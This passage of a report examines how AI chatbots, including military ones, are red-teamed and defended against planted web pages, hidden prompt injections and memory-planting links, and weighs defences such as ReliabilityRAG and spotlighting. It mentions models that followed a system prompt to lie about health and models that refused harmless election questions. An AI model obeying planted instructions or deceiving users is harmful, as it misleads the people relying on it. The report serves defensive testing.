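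CDAO planned two bounties, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *CDAO Launches First DOD AI Bias Bounty Focused on Unknown Risks* (2024). It is unclear whether the second took place. The Pentagon's January 2025 announcement mentions one earlier exercise with a financial bounty and dates it to spring 2024. This could be the second bounty, or the first with an imprecise date.

### Testing with selected participants

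Humane Intelligence also ran exercises for civil bodies, which Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. In a pilot for NIST in September and October 2024, 457 people signed up to test three AI systems. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. The travel adviser task is close to the subject of this report, though it didn't require anyone to plant a false page.

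The organisers then chose participants from the 30 highest scorers for a smaller event in October 2024. They held it with a US government partner that Kennedy and colleagues don't name. The participants tested office software from four companies, including software that based its answers on retrieved documents. They also judged whether a list of risks from NIST's generative-AI profile was useful for planning the tests. Selecting participants this way keeps some of the crowd's variety but drops people who found little in the first round.

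Kennedy and colleagues argue that companies' own testing teams miss problems because they aren't diverse enough and rely on the developer's idea of harm. This is a reasonable argument for outside testing, but their paper gives no failure rates and doesn't compare the public teams with professional ones. Some of the researchers work for Humane Intelligence, which ran the exercises.

### Testing the chatbots that soldiers use

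The need for such tests has grown because chatbots are now part of daily military work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, had more than 1.7 million users by August 2026, nine months after its launch, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). It started with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok in August.

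A former defence official said that the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency are involved in security tests of models before they join GenAI.mil, but didn't say what the tests include. ChatGPT is approved for sensitive unclassified information on the platform, but that approval rests on a standard for cloud security, so it doesn't show that the model's answers are accurate.

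GenAI.mil may also be vulnerable to planted pages. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that Gemini's answers there draw on stored copies of Google search results, which is meant to reduce hallucination. Some service members worry that these results could make the answers less reliable, though BGR reports no case of this. But the pages come from the same public web where Thomas Germain published his hot-dog article, and a stored copy might remain after the original page is gone.

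In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings in commercial technology, started a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT with the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. They asked companies to supply an "evaluation harness", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). A harness is software that sends test questions to an AI system, records the answers and scores them. DIU wants one that works with any contractor's AI, so that buyers can compare products.

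The harness must be able to run automated red teaming, including adversarial prompts, as Military Times reported in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). It must also simulate poor network connections and other stressful conditions. DIU wants testing to be continuous, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. This would be particularly useful for chatbots that search the web, because a chatbot that answers correctly one day may retrieve a new false page the next.

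DIU also wants to compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two working together. This could show whether a chatbot's false answers mislead anyone. Suppose clinicians answer 90% of test questions correctly on their own, and a chatbot that has read planted pages answers 70% correctly. If clinicians who use the chatbot still score 90%, they are probably catching its mistakes. If they drop to 75%, the attack is misleading them too. An attack success rate like StratCom's can't show this, because it measures only what the chatbot writes.

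So far these are requirements for a product, and DIU hasn't announced any results from it. Several other ideas are still proposals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon run its own tests instead of relying on vendors, set safety thresholds for buying AI, and red-team systems before using them.

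CISA, the US civil cybersecurity agency, argues in *AI Red Teaming* that AI red teaming should be part of ordinary software testing, a field with more than four decades of experience. Software developers rerun old tests after each change to check that nothing has broken. Similarly, whenever the model or system prompt changes, a health chatbot's owner could rerun every test that has produced a false answer.

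Allied guidance helps more with limiting harm than with finding flaws. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate advises using agents only for low-risk tasks, which makes undiscovered weaknesses less dangerous but does not remove the need to find them.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, also aims to build an AI red team through its SABER programme. According to HigherGov (2025), a website that collects government contract notices, the team would test self-driving ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years, not chatbots. The testers would attack these machines in realistic conditions, using physical methods. A similar test of a chatbot would cover its web search and memory as well as its model.

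| Activity | What it tests | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CDAO bias bounty | Bias in an open-source chatbot | Ran in January and February 2024 |
| CDAO medical pilot | Three models in two medical jobs | Finished in autumn 2024 |
| Event with an unnamed US government partner | Office software from four companies | Ran in October 2024 |
| Security tests for GenAI.mil | Models before they join the platform | In use, according to a former official |
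| Medical benchmark and playbook | Future medical products; exercises by other departments | Promised in January 2025 |
| SABER | Self-driving vehicles and aircraft | Sought contractors in 2025 |
| MYSTIC DEPOT | Any AI system, from any contractor | Sought proposals in March 2026 |
| Federation of American Scientists' plan | AI systems before and after purchase | A think tank's recommendation |

### Choosing which attacks to test

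An automated harness runs only the tests it is given, so specialists plan them using threat catalogues, which list known kinds of attack. Kennedy and colleagues name MITRE ATLAS and NIST's risk frameworks among the best known. MITRE is a non-profit that does research for the US government, and ATLAS sorts attacks on AI systems by what the attacker wants to achieve and how. A planner can pick out the attacks that someone could try on a particular chatbot and write a test for each.

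A catalogue can't show whether an attack would work on a particular chatbot or how likely anyone is to try it. Kennedy and colleagues also report a common criticism that such lists are too general to use without adapting them to the setting. The labels can also mislead. A planner who reads only NIST's heading "indirect prompt injection" might test pages with hidden instructions but overlook poisoned pages that simply contain a lie, which the category also covers.

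Threat analyses can cover some of what a catalogue leaves out. Hybrid CoE's March 2026 paper on Chinese and Russian information manipulation draws on published sources and an expert workshop in September 2025. It includes no tests of chatbots, but its findings suggest some. The Pravda network publishes in languages such as Irish and Welsh, which the paper argues are more vulnerable to manipulation because they have a small presence online. A tester could therefore put the same questions to a chatbot in English and Irish. The paper also describes networks of Chinese influencers who post large amounts of favourable material about Xinjiang and Tibet, which may eventually push AI search results towards the Chinese government's account. A tester could check which sources a chatbot uses for a question about Xinjiang.

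When a chatbot cites a Pravda site, this is much better evidence that it found the page through web search than that the network has manipulated its training data. The paper instead treats such citations as a sign of manipulated training data. A tester who accepted that conclusion might switch off web search to examine the model alone, and would then miss the more likely cause.

The AI laboratory at NATO's StratCom centre lists simulated audiences, artificial environments for training, and protecting elections from manipulation among its aims (NATO StratCom COE). These aims make it more plausible that the centre's seven-day campaign about heart medication took place in a simulation, but they don't confirm it. They also don't describe a method that another organisation could copy.

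### Would these methods find a planted page?

In a hypothetical example, a navy offers its sailors a health chatbot that searches the web. Divers must stop taking Ondorel, a fictional seasickness drug, 24 hours before a dive. An attacker publishes a page that looks like a diving clinic's and claims that Ondorel is safe up to the dive. Few other pages mention the drug and diving together, so when a diver asks about it, the chatbot finds the attacker's page and gives the wrong advice.

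The US Navy prohibits entering personal health information into GenAI.mil, but that rule wouldn't prevent this because a general question about a drug contains no personal information.

The navy needs to find both the chatbot's weakness, which is that it will treat a page like this as true, and the page itself, which is already misleading divers. A test that finds the weakness won't necessarily find the page.

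Automated prompting like the StratCom test's would probably find neither. Its prompts are designed to make a model write something it shouldn't, whereas the diver asks an innocent question and the chatbot's answer is meant to help. To find them, the program would need to send ordinary health questions and control what the chatbot retrieves.

Suppose the testers ask the chatbot 100 versions of the diver's question with only reliable pages in the search results, and it gets 2 wrong. They then add a fake clinic page to the results, and it gets 42 wrong, so the page raised the error rate by 40 percentage points. That figure assumes the chatbot always retrieves the fake page, so the testers also have to estimate how often it would do so in practice. If it retrieves the page in a quarter of searches, the page adds about 10 points to the error rate (0.25 × 40).

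A crowdsourced exercise might find the real page, but only by luck. Suppose 200 clinicians ask 20 questions each, and 1 question in 5,000 is about Ondorel and diving. The chance that anyone asks about it is about 55%, or 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰. If the chatbot gives the false advice half the time, and half of the clinicians who see it recognise the mistake, the chance of finding the problem falls to about 18%. Inviting diving doctors would help a great deal, because they are more likely to ask the question and to spot the wrong answer. But if the exercise uses models without web search, as a comparison of three models might, nobody will find the page.

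An expert red team has the best chance of finding the weakness. It can put its own false page into a private copy of the search results, where no real diver will see it, but only if the chatbot's owner lets it test retrieval. A team that can only type into the chat window would have little better chance than the clinicians. Even a team with full access could prove that the chatbot repeats false claims from web pages without discovering the Ondorel page.

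A threat catalogue wouldn't find the fake page either, though the team could use it as a reminder to test retrieval. Given Hybrid CoE's findings on small languages, the team might also try the question in Irish, where even fewer pages would compete with a fake one.

| | Automated prompting | Crowdsourced testing | Expert red team | Threat catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | A program, often another language model | Volunteers or paid members of the public | Specialists in security or the subject | Nobody; testers use it to plan |
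| Parts of the platform it reaches | Model and filters; retrieval if the program can alter search results | Whatever responds to typed requests, including retrieval if search is on | Any part the owner allows, including retrieval and memory | All parts, but only on paper |
| What testers count | Share of attempts that succeed | Findings that the judges accept | Attacks that work, with evidence | Listed attacks that have a test |
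| What it tends to miss | Harm from ordinary questions; answers it scores wrongly | Rare subjects; mistakes that sound right | Anything outside the agreed limits; how common a problem is | Whether an attack works; attacks not yet on the list |
| Finds the weakness? | Only with ordinary questions and a test page | Perhaps, with web search and the right experts | Probably, if it may test retrieval | No, but it can suggest the test |
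| Finds the real page? | Only by asking about the drug with live search | Only by luck | Only if it looks for such pages | No |

To find the real page, somebody has to question the live chatbot about Ondorel while the page is in its search results. A harness that tests the chatbot in a closed environment would never find the page. The navy could instead ask the live chatbot a list of important health questions every day and have a doctor check any answer that changes. This would catch the page only if someone had thought to include a question about Ondorel and diving.

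## Which protections work, and what do they cost?

When one in ten search results carries an attack, a chatbot can keep most of its accuracy by comparing the results. This works only if accurate pages outnumber false ones, so it is weakest in data voids, where accurate pages are scarce and planted ones are most effective. Defences against hidden instructions have done well in their developers' own tests, but most of those tested by outside researchers failed against attacks designed for each defence. All of these protections have drawbacks, usually losing useful sources, taking more computing time or leaving some questions unanswered.

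### Blocking and screening web pages

The simplest protection is a blocklist of sites that the platform won't retrieve. It stops known sites, but the platform has to keep adding new ones, and the Pravda network went from five known sites to 182 web addresses in a year. After Copilot stopped quoting the network's sites, it reportedly began quoting the network's social media posts instead.

Blocking is harder to justify for sites such as Reddit, where a planted comment may appear among hundreds of useful ones. Zhang and colleagues, who tested planted comments on deep-research agents, blocked one agent, Co-STORM, from using eight sites that carry user-written content. The agent then read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and ran no extra searches to replace the missing pages. The average score a language model gave its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

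This protection stops every comment planted on those sites, but it may harm the reports more than the grades indicate. The researchers warn that the grades mostly reflect how well the agent's model writes, and only weakly reflect which sources it used. Someone trying to cancel a Comcast subscription may learn more from other customers than from Comcast, and a report without those customers' advice could still get a good grade.

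A platform could instead have a second model read pages and reject those that look manipulated. Screening only user-written pages would increase the agents' model calls by 7–11%, and screening every page would increase them by 33–61%. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many planted comments this screening would catch.

Rejecting honest pages by mistake could be a bigger drawback than the computing the screen requires. Suppose one page in 1,000 is planted, and the screen catches 90% of planted pages but also rejects 2% of honest ones. It would then reject about 22 honest pages for each planted page it caught.

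A perplexity filter, which rejects text that is unusually hard to predict, needs less computing power. It suits older attacks, in which software produced garbled passages. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions on 300 snippets with planted text and 300 without. A randomly chosen planted snippet was more predictable than a randomly chosen ordinary one 62–68% of the time, so the filter would tend to remove real people's posts and keep the planted ones.

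Checking the finished report didn't help either. The researchers compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question, and found the two more alike than clean reports on different questions about the same subject. Reports on the same question should be more alike anyway, so a better benchmark would be the similarity between two clean reports on one question. The researchers are probably still right that this check wouldn't work, since one extra recommendation barely changes a long report, and a real platform has no clean copy to compare it with.

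### Comparing pages with one another

A platform can also check whether pages corroborate each other. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) does this and also gives more weight to pages that the search engine ranks higher. The researchers reason that an attacker will find it harder to reach first place than tenth, because search companies have fought manipulation for over two decades.

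Suppose a chatbot retrieves ten pages about the Tarnholm ferry, eight accurate and two false. The method first has the model answer the visitor's question from each page separately. A second, smaller model then compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. The software finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't conflict. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked pages. Here it would choose the eight accurate pages, and the model would write its final answer from those alone.

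Shen and colleagues tested this with three models. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini when one of the ten retrieved pages contained an instruction meant to make the model give the attacker's answer. The RealtimeQA and Natural Questions scores are percentages of correct answers, and the biography scores are grades out of 100 given by another model.

| Task and method | No attack | Attack in the top-ranked page | Attack in the tenth page |
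|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, no defence | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| RealtimeQA, with ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Natural Questions, no defence | 67 | 31 | 41 |
| Natural Questions, with ReliabilityRAG | 66 | 60 | 65 |
| Biographies, no defence | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| Biographies, with ReliabilityRAG | 80 | 78 | 79 |

The defence barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack. Attacks still had some effect, and with a smaller model, Mistral-7B, an attack in the tenth page cut accuracy on RealtimeQA from 70% to 60%. Shen and colleagues report similar trends when the planted page contained a false statement instead of an instruction.

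The main drawback is the extra computing. With ten pages, the platform needs 11 answers from the main model instead of one, plus 45 comparisons by the smaller model (10 × 9 ÷ 2). For 50 pages, the researchers reduced the work by drawing 20 small samples, with higher-ranked pages more likely to be included. This version was weaker against an attack in the top-ranked page, where GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 77% to 69%.

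The researchers prove that the method very probably excludes every malicious page if it compares many pages, the attacker controls at most a fifth of them, and the smaller model seldom misjudges a contradiction. If that model never made a mistake, the result would hold as long as the attacker controlled less than half of the pages. In tests on other data, the model was right about 91% of the time on ordinary examples and 70% on deliberately difficult ones.

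A data void breaks the first of these conditions. If the search finds only the ferry company's timetable and three false pages, the false pages form the largest group that agrees. The method would discard the timetable even if it ranked first, because the method uses ranking only to choose between groups of equal size.

Agreement between pages is also poor evidence when they copy one another. The same English article can appear on dozens of Pravda sites, and those copies should count as one source. ReliabilityRAG compares the pages' answers but not their origins, so a platform that used it would need a separate check for copying.

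When there is little evidence for a claim, a platform can warn the user, for example by adding that only one website mentions a Sunday service and that the ferry company's timetable doesn't list one. A warning takes little effort to add and keeps the information available, but it only works if the user notices it, and the AI summaries in NPR's test rarely included one.

### Google's rule against manipulating AI answers

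Search companies can also act against the people who publish false pages. Google changed its spam policy on 15 May 2026 to cover AI answers, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The old version defined spam as deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems "into ranking content highly", and the new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", as Schwartz reports in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Google told reporters that the change only clarified rules it already enforced, according to Ticong.

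Google may rank sites that break its policy lower or remove them from its results. It finds them with automated systems and, when needed, human reviewers. The policy also forbids tactics that attackers use against chatbots. It bans hidden text, such as white words on a white background, which can give chatbots instructions that human readers don't see. It also bans republishing or translating other sites' material in bulk without adding anything, which fairly describes what the Pravda network does.

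Google's guide for website owners extends the ban on bulk pages to cover publishing a separate page for every way someone might phrase a question, if the main purpose is to manipulate AI answers. The GEO industry may find this rule awkward.

Penalising a whole site is a poor response to a false comment on a good page, because demoting a Reddit thread would also hide the honest replies. Search Engine Journal adds that planted text is hard to catch because it reads like real advice.

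When a respected website carries another company's article mainly so that the article benefits from the site's good search ranking, Google's reviewers can penalise those pages in most of the world. In the European Economic Area, Google may instead rank them separately from the rest of the site.

The BBC returned to the subject after the policy changed. India TV reports that researchers had seen chatbots add warnings, flag low-confidence answers and sometimes leave out questionable sites. Manipulators were moving to social media, influencers' posts and video. The BBC still advised checking chatbots' answers elsewhere. These observations suggest that companies have made the hot-dog trick harder, but nobody can say how much harder without success rates from before and after.

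In a related tactic, companies publish "best of" lists that put themselves first. Lily Ray, the search specialist who gave Thomas Germain his idea, looked at 100 searches for business software. When Google's AI answers cited such a list, they left its publisher out of the recommendation 83% of the time, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*.

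This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the new rule caused the omissions. The model may simply favour better-known products. As Rijo points out, Ray also has a commercial interest, because firms like hers help websites recover from Google's penalties. The 83% figure covers companies praising themselves on their own sites, which is easier to detect than praise from seemingly unconnected accounts like those Tang and colleagues found.

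Google doesn't claim to have solved the problem. Its search specialist John Mueller was asked in an October interview about lists written to do well in AI search, and he said the systems would catch up eventually, according to *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026).

### Cleaning training data and checking the answers

Protections for search do nothing about falsehoods a model has already learned. To keep falsehoods out of the training data, a developer can filter pages by source or remove duplicates. Removing duplicates is less contentious because nobody has to judge a publisher's politics. It also removed about half of the state-media articles that Li and colleagues found in FineWeb.

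Filtering by source removes a larger share of the training data in small languages. A developer who excluded all state media would lose more than a sixth of FineWeb's Uyghur pages from 2025, including ordinary news and weather reports.

A crawl audit like DFRLab's can tell a developer what to remove, but it finds only operations that somebody has already exposed.

A developer can also check the finished model's answers. Alber and colleagues, who poisoned medical models with a small share of false text, tested a checker built on a biomedical knowledge graph. The graph is a database of known relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. The checker picks out the medical claims in an answer and flags the answer if any of them has no match in the graph. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

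Its F1 score, which combines recall (*R*, the share of harmful content caught) and precision (*P*, the share of flags that were correct), was 85.7%. Since F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R), precision was about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of flags in ordinary use, because harmful answers would be rarer than in the test.

The checker doesn't depend on how a falsehood got into the model, so it could also catch one from a planted web page. But someone must already have recorded the truth. The checker might flag a sound new treatment because the graph is out of date, and it would not catch the invented story about Igor Grosu and the sheep, because no database records which statements a politician never made.

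### Separating instructions from data

Developers can protect a model against hidden instructions by training it to rank instructions by source. They give it examples in which instructions conflict and reward it for following the system prompt over the user, and the user over anything in a web page. They can also mark for the model where untrusted text, such as a web page, begins and ends.

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) reported in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that, in an early test, marking cut the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2%, with little effect on the model's ordinary work. But the attacks in that test weren't designed to defeat the marking.

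Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including marking and models trained to ignore commands in data. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

These defences are still useful against common attacks. Most of the hidden instructions that Khodayari and Acharya found on the web follow a few templates, so a defence that stops only those would still stop most attacks on chatbots today. It would give much less protection against a state agency with time to study one product. A report that gives an attack success rate of 2% should therefore also describe the attacker.

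Ranking instructions also has a drawback, because it gives the most authority to whoever writes the system prompt. This helps a company defend against a malicious web page, but it would make a model more obedient to a dishonest operator. In Modi and colleagues' 2025 experiment, four of five models followed a system prompt that told them to lie about health. A model can refuse such a prompt only if it ranks some of its developer's rules above the system prompt.

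Ranking instructions by their source does little against "Summarize with AI" links that plant notes in an assistant's memory, because the instruction arrives in the user's own message. The protection here is to let users see and delete what the assistant has saved, as Microsoft's Copilot does. This costs the company little, but users have to remember to check. An assistant could help by asking the user before it saves a note that tells it to trust a particular company.

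### Is it better not to answer?

A chatbot can avoid giving false answers by declining to answer. People often read NewsGuard's audits as evidence that companies gave up this protection. Between August 2024 and August 2025, non-responses in the audits fell from 31% to 0%, while false answers rose from 18% to 35%.

The two changes happened together, but one didn't necessarily cause the other. Over the same year, chatbots gained wider access to web search, companies replaced their models, and NewsGuard tested new claims. Any of these could have raised the rate of false answers.

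The monthly figures don't fit well with the idea that false answers rose because chatbots left fewer questions unanswered. By July 2025 non-responses had already fallen to 5%, yet false answers stood at 20%, only two points higher than the year before. The false-answer rate then rose 15 points in a single month, while non-responses fell by only five. Even if every newly answered question had produced a falsehood, that would explain at most five of the 15 points.

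Answering more questions may still have contributed to the rise in false answers. If the claims were equally difficult in both years and nothing else changed, then of every 31 questions that chatbots used to leave unanswered, they would have answered 17 with falsehoods and 14 with debunks. If a false answer did as much harm as a debunk did good, leaving the questions unanswered would have been slightly better. It would have been much better for a question about stopping heart medication, where a false answer could kill.

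But refusing to answer can do harm if it sends people to a worse source. In NPR's test, search results failed to challenge false narratives more often than chatbots did, so some users who were refused an answer and searched instead would have found only the false claim. After NPR found errors in Bing's AI summaries, Microsoft removed the summaries for those questions, which left users with only the ordinary search results.

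Chatbots can also refuse some subjects more than others. Chinese chatbots often decline to discuss subjects sensitive to Beijing, which protects the government's account from correction. In Williams and colleagues' test of election prompts, two models that refused some malicious requests also refused harmless questions about elections. A chatbot that declined only when its sources were few or contradictory would avoid some of this, because its refusals would depend on the evidence rather than the subject.

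### Reporting a false answer

Outsiders who find a security flaw in ordinary software can usually report it privately through an established process, so that the company can fix it before criminals learn of it. In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), Britain's NCSC and AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether this could work for AI, concentrating on safeguard bypasses, which include jailbreaks.

Professional Security reports on advice that proposes two kinds of programme. A bounty programme pays people who find ways around a chatbot's protections, and a disclosure programme gives them a way to report what they find. The advice draws partly on AISI's experience of judging a public contest in attacking AI agents.

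Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* sets out the main principles for public disclosure programmes. A programme needs a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as a success. The company should look for weaknesses itself and deal with those it finds before inviting the public. Each report should have its own identifier and be easy to reproduce. The two agencies warn that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They leave open how to judge a bypass's severity when nobody knows where a company will use the model, and how to handle a bypass that works on several companies' models.

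A false answer is hard to fit into such a scheme. The same question may produce a different answer the next day, so the report is hard to reproduce. It is also unclear who should fix the problem. If a doctor notices that the navy's chatbot gives divers the wrong advice about Ondorel, the website could delete the false page, the search engine could demote it, or the navy could block it. Google accepts spam reports from the public but says it uses them to improve its automated systems, so a report may not get that page removed.

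Developers' bug bounties have tended to exclude false answers. When OpenAI opened its bounty in 2023, it excluded the content of its models' replies, reasoning that such problems aren't separate bugs that somebody can fix directly. A bounty that Anthropic ran in 2025 paid for jailbreaks that defeated its safeguards against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not for false answers.

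In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers who find jailbreaks still had no safe and reliable way to report them, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work for organisations that support or carry out AI safety research, so they know the problem first-hand and have an interest in better terms for researchers.

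A company's published rules partly determine what it treats as a flaw. In a factsheet for EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, Sessa compares the policies of 11 leading chatbots. She checks whether they explicitly mention misinformation, what related conduct they forbid (such as scams and impersonation), how users can report problems, and what happens to people who break the terms of service. She notes that the companies' public documents vary in clarity and accessibility.

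Conduct rules give a company grounds to close a propagandist's account, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. They can't deter someone who publishes a web page to mislead chatbots and never opens an account. The user who reads the resulting false answer has broken no rule, and needs the company to provide a way to report the answer and someone to trace the page behind it.
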